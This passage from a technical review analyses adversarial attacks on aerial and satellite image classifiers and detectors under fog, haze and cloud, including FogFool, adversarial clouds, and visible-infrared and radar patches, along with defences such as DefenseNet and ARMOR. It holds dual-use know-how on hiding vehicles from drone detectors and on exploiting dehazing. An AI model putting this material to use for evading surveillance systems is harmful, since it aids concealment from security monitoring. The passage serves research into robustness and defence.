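Four tests on the same unseen networks could separate these effects:

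| Image | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Unoptimised fog | Errors from fog alone |
| Unoptimised fog with a random smooth pattern of up to 9.6 steps | Errors from fog and extra texture |
| Clear scene with FogFool's optimised pattern added | Errors from the pattern without the fog |
| Unoptimised fog with a PGD perturbation of up to 9.6 steps | Whether a smooth pattern transfers better than a pixel attack with the same advantage |

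The unoptimised fog should go through the same 20 rounds of smoothing as the attack, because otherwise it would contain more fine detail than the attacked version.

On UC Merced, ResNet50 tended to label attacked images "golf course", and DenseNet201 tended to label them "river". Each network may simply tend to classify foggy scenes this way. If ordinary fog produced the same wrong labels, but less often, the optimisation would be strengthening an existing effect of fog. In the 2024 cloud attack, the errors also depended on the network, with VGG16 tending towards "intersection" and DenseNet121 towards "sparse residential".

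Both papers include maps of the image areas that most influence a classifier. In one example from Zhuang and colleagues, ResNet50 responds mainly to an aeroplane in the clear image and to the surrounding ground in the attacked one. The cloud paper has a similar example. Neither paper includes a map for an image with ordinary fog or cloud, which might also weaken the response to a small object.

### JPEG compression and smoothing

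Zhuang and colleagues tested whether FogFool survives two kinds of processing that can remove perturbations, using UC Merced only. One was JPEG compression at a quality setting of 50. The other was total variation smoothing, which discarded a random half of the pixels and rebuilt the image with as little difference between neighbouring pixels as possible. The paper reports these success rates in its text:

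| Network and processing | FogFool | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, JPEG | 30.1% | 28.1% | 21.6% |
| DenseNet121, total variation smoothing | 68.3% | 22.8% | 23.8% |

FogFool's success rate against ResNet50 was 96.62 per cent before JPEG compression, which removed most of its effect. After compression, FogFool led AutoAttack by about eight images out of 385. Fog alone could explain that lead, since a network that misclassifies a few per cent of ordinary foggy images may misclassify more of them after compression.

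The difference on DenseNet121 is much larger, and smoothness probably helps to explain it. Total variation smoothing removes fine patterns first, and FogFool has already removed most of these from its own perturbation. But the same processing damages a foggy scene more than a clear one. In its standard form, the method chooses the image u that gives the lowest value of

½ · (squared difference between u and the input) + μ · (total variation of u)

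where μ sets the strength of the smoothing. If fog multiplies the contrast of both the input and the output by t, the first term shrinks by t² and the second by t. The effect on the scene is the same as raising μ to μ/t. With t = 0.4, the smoothing is in effect 2.5 times as strong. This calculation leaves out the fog's own texture and the discarded pixels, but it shows how the processing could erase roads and buildings behind fog while leaving them visible in a clear image.

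Some of the 68.3 per cent may therefore be errors that smoothing would cause in any foggy image. There was no control using ordinary fog smoothed in the same way, and the rates for AutoAttack and PGD can't serve as a baseline because those attacks used clear scenes.

Other studies do not support the idea that a perturbation survives compression just because it looks like cloud. Sun and colleagues scored both their attacked images and ordinary cloudy images after JPEG compression. Before compression, the adversarial cloud lowered DAFNet's F-measure by 0.568 more than an ordinary cloud did. After compression, the difference was 0.169, so the optimisation kept only 30 per cent of its effect. By the same calculation, PGD kept 39 per cent, and the other four pixel attacks kept between 53 and 75 per cent.

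Blurring the mask during the attack may explain the different results. FogFool blurs its mask 20 times. Sun and colleagues adjust their cloud mask pixel by pixel without blurring it, so their cloud can still contain fine noise.

The 2024 paper on cloud attacks against scene classifiers also used JPEG at quality 50 on UC Merced. It found that compression had very little effect on the basic iterative attack, and suggests that cloud and block patterns may lose more of their effect. In the FogFool tests, compression removed most of the effect of PGD, which is almost the same as the basic iterative attack. The two studies used different networks and perhaps different budgets. The FogFool paper doesn't give its budgets, which makes its compression results hard to interpret too, because compression removes a perturbation of 2 brightness steps much more easily than one of 12.

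### The untested change of weather

All these experiments test the attack on the image it was computed or selected for, on other networks, or after image processing. Sun and colleagues come closest to combining an attack with separate weather, but they computed each pixel perturbation on a cloudy image and tested it under the same cloud.

A change of weather matters mainly if the attacker has to prepare one fog layer in advance for later images of a place. Suppose the attacker computes FogFool's mask on a clear image, and the next image of the same place has real haze with t = 0.5. Together, the mask and the haze leave the scene with 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent of its contrast, while the optimised pattern keeps its full strength. The raw success rate would probably rise, but ordinary fog also causes many errors at that contrast, so the adjusted rate could rise or fall.

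A simpler test would change only the density of the computed fog, and would need no new images. An experimenter could keep the finished mask and vary λ, the fog's share of the image. The largest optimised change would then be 16λ brightness steps, and the scene would keep 1 − λ of its contrast. For a linear classifier, this is equivalent to a change of 16λ/(1 − λ) steps in clear air.

| Fog share λ | Largest optimised change | Scene contrast kept | Equivalent change in clear air |
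|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.2 steps | 80% | 4 steps |
| 0.4 | 6.4 steps | 60% | 10.7 steps |
| 0.6 | 9.6 steps | 40% | 24 steps |
| 0.8 | 12.8 steps | 20% | 64 steps |

By this estimate, a mask designed at λ = 0.6 would lose more than half its influence at 0.4 and about five-sixths at 0.2, though real networks could differ considerably. FogFool's 20 steps might still be enough in thinner fog if most of the images it fools are misclassified by a large margin. But if many images only just cross into a wrong class, a small drop in density could restore the right label.

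## Defences when the weather changes

Most defences against attacks on overhead images have been tested only on clear images or one kind of simulated cloud. The main exception is ARMOR, a training method for car detectors, which still beat ordinary training in simulated bad weather, though by a smaller margin than in clear images. Removing haze from an image before classifying it can help the attacker, because it restores patterns on the ground to full strength and amplifies perturbations added to the image file.

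### Inverting the haze equation

Anyone who knows the transmission t and the airlight A can recover the clear scene by rearranging the haze equation:

J = (I − (1 − t)A) / t

If a pattern on the ground adds δ to the clear scene, haze reduces it to tδ, and dividing by t restores it to δ. At t = 0.5, a pattern that adds 8 brightness steps to the clear scene adds only 4 to the hazy image, but 8 again to the restored one.

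Dehazing enlarges a perturbation that was added to the file after the haze, because it divides the perturbation by the transmission t even though the haze never weakened it. The restored image is J + δ/t, where J is the haze-free image and δ is the perturbation. A change of 8/255 becomes 16/255 at t = 0.5 and 32/255 at t = 0.25, unless clipping at black or white limits it.

The linear classifier from the earlier example shows how this affects the label. It scores the clear scene +2, the attack changes that score by −3, and a negative score means a wrong label. Each cell gives the score in haze with t = 0.5, then the score after perfect haze removal.

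| Offset from the haze | No attack | Pattern on the ground | Perturbation added to the hazy file |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 → +2 | −0.5 → −1 | −2 → −4 |
| +0.8 | +1.8 → +2 | +0.3 → −1 | −1.2 → −4 |
| −1.2 | −0.2 → +2 | −1.7 → −1 | −3.2 → −4 |

In the last row, removing the haze corrects an error that the haze alone had caused. In the middle row, the haze had blocked the ground attack, and removing it makes the attack work again.

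Dehazing software has to estimate t, the fraction of light that passes through the haze. If the true value is 0.5, an estimate of 0.7 restores the ground pattern to only 71 per cent of its strength, while an estimate of 0.4 raises it to 125 per cent. Software that misclassifies pale ground as haze would exaggerate the contrast of a pattern painted on a pale roof.

### Learned haze removal

A neural network trained to remove haze from images doesn't have to divide by an estimate of how much light passed through the haze. It can smooth away noise and fill in plausible detail, so it might erase a faint perturbation or magnify it.

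Vasilescu, Neacșu and Faur (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Adversarially-Robust Transformers for Single-Image Dehazing*, found both effects in three haze-removal networks. They measured the error between each restored image and the true clear one on a logarithmic scale, converted roughly to brightness steps here. On a standard set of outdoor photographs, one network's typical error was 5.3 steps. Random noise with a typical size of 2.5 steps raised it only to 5.7, but a PGD perturbation of at most one step per pixel raised it to about 39. Dividing by the transmission t would magnify a perturbation that much only if t were about 0.03, when the ground is almost invisible.

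The networks also failed on overhead images when attacked. In 50 drone photographs, the hazy images differed from the clear ones by about 46 steps. Haze removal reduced the difference to about 25 steps, but under a one-step attack it increased the difference to 58. Results on 50 Google Earth images from RICE-1 were similar. Vasilescu and colleagues then trained the networks further on attacked photographs. Under the same attack, the networks now brought the drone images closer to the clear ones, but brought the Google Earth images little or no closer.

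These attacks aimed to spoil the restored image, not to change a label. In *Fooling the Image Dehazing Models by First Order Gradient*, Gui, Cong and colleagues (2023) tested how such damage affects labelling. They passed the output of an attacked haze-removal network to a second network, trained on clear city images to label every pixel, and the second network's accuracy fell. They also designed an attack that makes the haze-removal network return the hazy image almost unchanged. An attacker could use it to prevent haze removal on a day when haze alone causes errors.

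Even without an attacker, the benefit of haze removal depends on the method. Zhou and colleagues applied several haze-removal methods to hazy drone images before running a detector trained on clear images. The detector's accuracy varied noticeably between methods, but much less when they trained it on dehazed images.

No one appears to have published an experiment in which they photographed or simulated an adversarial patch under haze, removed the haze and then ran a scene classifier. The experiment would be easy to run with simulated haze, and the unattacked images would need to go through the same haze removal for a fair comparison.

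### DefenseNet

Sun and colleagues built a network, DefenseNet, to defend against their own adversarial cloud. It is meant to turn an attacked cloudy image into a clear one before another network, DAFNet, marks the conspicuous objects. The defence does not change DAFNet.

Training used 1,400 satellite images and alternated between two steps:

1. Compute an adversarial cloud for each image, using DAFNet's gradients.
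2. Adjust DefenseNet so that its output is closer to the original clear image.

In the second step, DefenseNet also received a copy of each attacked image with random changes to its exposure and cloud. An extra loss term penalised differences between its outputs for the two versions. The random copies were meant to prepare it for attacks that were not in its training data.

Sun and colleagues tested DefenseNet on 600 other images. They also applied their training method to FFA-Net, an existing haze-removal network. The table gives DAFNet's F-measure, which was 0.905 on clear images. They trained DefenseNet only on the adversarial cloud, not on the five pixel attacks listed below it in the table.

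| Cloudy image with | No defence | DefenseNet | FFA-Net, same training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.825 | 0.775 | 0.832 |
| Adversarial cloud | 0.257 | 0.823 | 0.818 |
| PGD | 0.138 | 0.724 | 0.778 |
| FGSM | 0.288 | 0.647 | 0.700 |
| NI-FGSM | 0.152 | 0.470 | 0.651 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.129 | 0.453 | 0.649 |
| VMI-FGSM | 0.133 | 0.327 | 0.534 |

DefenseNet recovered nearly all the performance lost to the attack it was trained on, and between a quarter and nearly nine-tenths of that lost to the new attacks. Without the random copies, the average score over all six attacks fell from 0.574 to 0.427.

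The first row is the most informative about a change of weather. DefenseNet made results on ordinary cloud worse, and after it was applied, DAFNet scored higher on images with an adversarial cloud (0.823) than on images with a harmless one (0.775). DefenseNet was trained only on adversarial clouds, so it may have learned to remove that pattern rather than cloud in general. The FFA-Net version has less of this problem.

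The same noise method generated all the clouds used in training and testing. Sun and colleagues did not test real cloud, uniform haze or darker scenes. They also report no score for clear images sent through DefenseNet, though clear images would make up most of a satellite's useful output. They computed every attack on the object-marking network alone. An attacker who knew about DefenseNet could compute the gradient through both networks, and the table doesn't show how well the defence would work against that attack.

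### Weighting sensors by the weather

Instead of repairing the image, an operator could rely on several sensors and give most weight to those that suit the weather. Chen and Chu (2023), in *Adversarial Defense in Aerial Detection*, proposed this for an optical camera, an infrared camera and synthetic aperture radar, which forms images from its own microwave pulses and works through cloud. Each sensor's detector gives a probability that a target is present, and the pipeline combines them:

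P = αP_optical + βP_infrared + γP_radar

If P reaches a threshold, a person checks the images.

Each sensor starts with three shares. Infrared gains 0.04 of a share for every degree above 0 °C. Optical and infrared each lose 0.02 of a share per rain level (out of 40) and 0.1 per cloud level (out of 10). Each sensor's weight is its number of shares divided by the total.

| Weather | Optical | Infrared | Radar |
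|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C, dry and cloudless | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 0 °C, heaviest rain and cloud | 22% | 22% | 56% |

The weights adapt too little to the weather. In the worst weather, an optical camera that can see only cloud still gets 22 per cent of the weight. If both cameras see nothing, radar needs a probability of 81 per cent for the total to reach the 45 per cent threshold that Chen and Chu used.

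Chen and Chu tested the pipeline in ten runs of a commercial wargame. The optical sensor found the target in five runs, infrared in six, radar in eight and the sensors combined in nine. But no detector analysed an attacked image, because they represented the attack by drawing each sensor's detection probability at random from a range of roughly 40 to 60 per cent. The weather also hardly affected the results, because their formulas subtract only one percentage point for complete cloud cover, although the paper describes a 10 per cent loss for each cloud level.

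Averaging alone would produce an advantage like this. A number drawn evenly from 40 to 60 is above 45 about 75 per cent of the time, while the average of three such numbers is above 45 about 93 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 55, averaging would instead cut the success rate from 25 per cent to 7 per cent.

### Fooling several sensors at once

Chen and Chu acknowledge that attackers can target each of the three sensors, but they drew the three probabilities independently. The pipeline therefore relies on the assumption that an attack on one sensor leaves the others working. In warm, dry weather the two cameras have 70 per cent of the weight. A patch that hid a vehicle completely from both would limit the combined score to 30 per cent, below the threshold, however clearly the radar detected it.

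Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, designed a patch to fool detectors in both visible and infrared images. It relies on dark colours warming up more in sunlight than pale ones. They photographed printed colours with visible and infrared cameras, trained a small network to predict each colour's infrared brightness, and optimised one colour pattern for both kinds of image. On their own drone images, the patch hid 71.5 per cent of the vehicles that the detector YOLOv5 would otherwise have found, compared with 15.6 per cent for random patches. They also printed the patch on foam boards 1.2 metres square and hid vehicles from drones.

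The infrared half of this attack needs the sun. Long and colleagues model the surface temperature as

T_surface = (aG/(εσ) + T_air⁴)^(1/4)

where a is the share of sunlight the colour absorbs, G is the strength of the sunlight, ε is the emissivity (how readily the surface radiates heat) and σ is a physical constant. With air at 20 °C, an emissivity of 0.9 and their absorption figures of 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white, the formula gives a gap of about 72 degrees in full sun of 1,000 watts per square metre. Under thick cloud at 100 watts, the gap is about 12 degrees. It is zero at night. Real gaps are smaller because the formula leaves out cooling by the air, but the trend is the same. Long and colleagues argue that some sunlight is present in all weather, and show examples, but give no success rates for sun and cloud separately.

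Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, avoid the need for sunlight by combining materials with different emissivities. Coated aluminium has an emissivity of about 0.15 and looks cold in infrared, while ceramic has one of about 0.90 and looks hot. A surface radiates εσT⁴, so a change in temperature multiplies the radiation from both materials by the same factor, and the ceramic stays about six times as bright. They tested the patch in simulated scenes with varying temperature and light.

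Their formula omits reflected heat, which they consider minor in typical driving conditions. It may not be minor when the patch is viewed from above, because shiny metal reflects the sky. With reflection included, the contrast between the materials is proportional to T⁴ − T_sky⁴. If the patch is at 20 °C, a clear sky radiates like a surface at −20 °C, and low cloud radiates like one at 15 °C, then the cloud removes about 85 per cent of the contrast. Both infrared methods would then weaken under cloud, which is also when Chen and Chu's pipeline shifts weight towards radar.

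Radar can also be attacked. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, designed a patch that weakens part of the radar signal, and report that it lowers detection and transfers well between models. An attacker would still have to combine it with a patch for the two cameras, and none of these papers tests that combination.

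Many systems feed data from all the sensors into one network rather than averaging separate predictions, and that network can fail when only one input is attacked. In an early example, *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* (2020) reports that stronger PGD perturbations of the colour image alone reduced one measure of overlap between predicted and true areas from 52.8 to 36.9 per cent. Attacking only the infrared image reduced it from 55.2 to 40.6 per cent. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes a newer attack that makes the visible and infrared evidence point to different locations for the same object.

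Multispectral networks with similar accuracy on clear images can depend on different inputs. *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks* (2023) compared overhead image classifiers that combine colour and near-infrared early with others that combine them late. Their accuracy was nearly identical, but the late-combining classifiers relied far more on near-infrared, and the early-combining ones were more sensitive to damaged colour images. Haze affects visible light more than near-infrared, so an operator expecting haze might prefer the late design, though an attacker could then concentrate on the near-infrared band.

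### ARMOR

*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) changes how a detector learns, so it needs no extra sensor or cleaning step. The team designed it for sites with only a few hundred labelled images, and tested it on the side-street images and roof patches of Du and colleagues. Training has three phases. The first is ordinary training on images of the site. In the second, everything outside the boxes around the cars is blacked out, and each car gets a patch of random colours. The third adds the original images back, because a detector trained only on blacked-out images reports many cars that aren't there.

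The attacker can place one printed patch on a car's roof. For the "transferred" patch, the attacker has the original detector and the same street images but knows nothing about the defence. For the "defence-aware" patch, the attacker also has the defended detector and optimises directly against it. The attacker designs both patches under random changes of size, angle, brightness, contrast and noise.

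The table gives the average detection confidence for the cars. The weather tests use the same seven-way mixture of filters as Du and colleagues. The fine-tuned detector was trained on the site's images with that weather added, but without ARMOR's other steps.

| Test images | Patch | Original detector | Fine-tuned | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | None | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Clear | Transferred | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
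| Clear | Defence-aware | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Weather | Random | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Weather | Transferred | 0.23 | 0.34–0.35 | 0.61 |
| Weather | Defence-aware | 0.23 | 0.34–0.35 | 0.54 |

Bad weather made the defence-aware patch less effective against the fine-tuned detector, whose confidence rose from 0.14 to about 0.35. ARMOR's confidence fell from 0.62 to 0.54, so its lead over that detector shrank from 0.48 to about 0.2.

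The weather lowered ARMOR's confidence in the cars generally, which helps to explain its fall, but hardly changed its resistance to the pattern itself. With random patches, its confidence was 0.87 in clear images and 0.73 in weather. Compared with these figures, the transferred pattern lowered confidence by 16 per cent in both conditions, and the defence-aware pattern lowered it by 29 per cent in clear images and 26 per cent in weather.

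Weather augmentation alone gave the detector little protection from an attacker who knew about it. Adding it to ordinary training raised the detector's confidence from 0.18 to 0.36 under the transferred patch, but only from 0.11 to 0.14 under the defence-aware patch.

ARMOR was trained on all seven filters, so these results don't cover unfamiliar weather. It was not trained on motion blur, which was tested with toy cars driven by pull-back motors. On cars without the patch, its average confidence was only 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the fine-tuned detector. Wang and colleagues suspect that ARMOR depends more on the appearance of the car itself, which blur changes. Thick haze also softens that appearance, so it might cause a similar loss of confidence. On cars with the patch, ARMOR still did better than the fine-tuned detector, at 0.59 against 0.23.

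On real cars in the side street, a printed transferred patch reduced average confidence to 0.01 for the original detector, 0.38 for the fine-tuned one and 0.75 for ARMOR. Wang and colleagues note that the patch could be in bright or dark spots, but they don't report results separately for each. In digital tests, their most effective version of the defence-aware attack reduced ARMOR's confidence to 0.48, just below the usual detection threshold of 0.5.

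### Adversarial training of scene classifiers

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training set. The protection it gives scene classifiers in clear air may not carry over to haze if the attacker alters the image file. By the earlier linear calculation, haze with t = 0.5 halves the size of the perturbation a classifier can withstand.

In *Robust Representation Learning Based on Deep Mutual Information for Scene Classification* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025), an undefended classifier was right on 85 per cent of attacked images when each pixel could change by up to 0.03 of the full scale, which is close to 8/255, but on only 51 per cent when the limit was 0.06. If a network behaved like the linear classifier, the smaller attack would do as much damage in haze with t = 0.5 as the larger one does in clear air.

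The MIDANet defence trains a network on labelled clean images and unlabelled attacked ones, which are generated with FGSM and PGD at five strengths. It encourages the network to extract features that don't reveal whether an image is clean or attacked. The same approach could treat hazy images as a third kind.

*Towards Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Images* (2025) combines adversarial training with augmentation for images that record many narrow bands of wavelength. The augmentation varies the spectra and keeps neighbouring pixels consistent. It improved robustness against AutoAttack by 21.34 per cent and accuracy on unattacked images by 2.68 per cent. Fine haze weakens short wavelengths more than long ones, so training on varied spectra might also help in haze. However, the reported gains are for attacked and clean images, not hazy ones.

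Other recent defences, like DefenseNet, clean the image before it is classified. *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (2023) trains a model on unattacked images from the target dataset so that it can replace an attacked image with a more typical one. If that dataset contains only clear scenes, haze is also untypical, and the model might remove it, leave it or add false ground detail beneath it. *Dual-Domain Adversarial Purification for Robust Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) reports a good balance between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on attacked ones, using the UC Merced and AID datasets. *Improving adversarial robustness in remote sensing scene classification via non-local feature decoupling* (2026) reports success against "known and unknown attacks" on those two datasets and NWPU-RESISC45, where "unknown" refers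 to the attack method, not the weather.

No accuracy figures appear to be available for any of these scene-classifier defences on hazy, cloudy or darker images. A test could use the REOBench filters to produce such images. It would have to compute attacks against the defended classifier in each condition, because a perturbation computed on a clear image might fail in haze for reasons unrelated to the defence.
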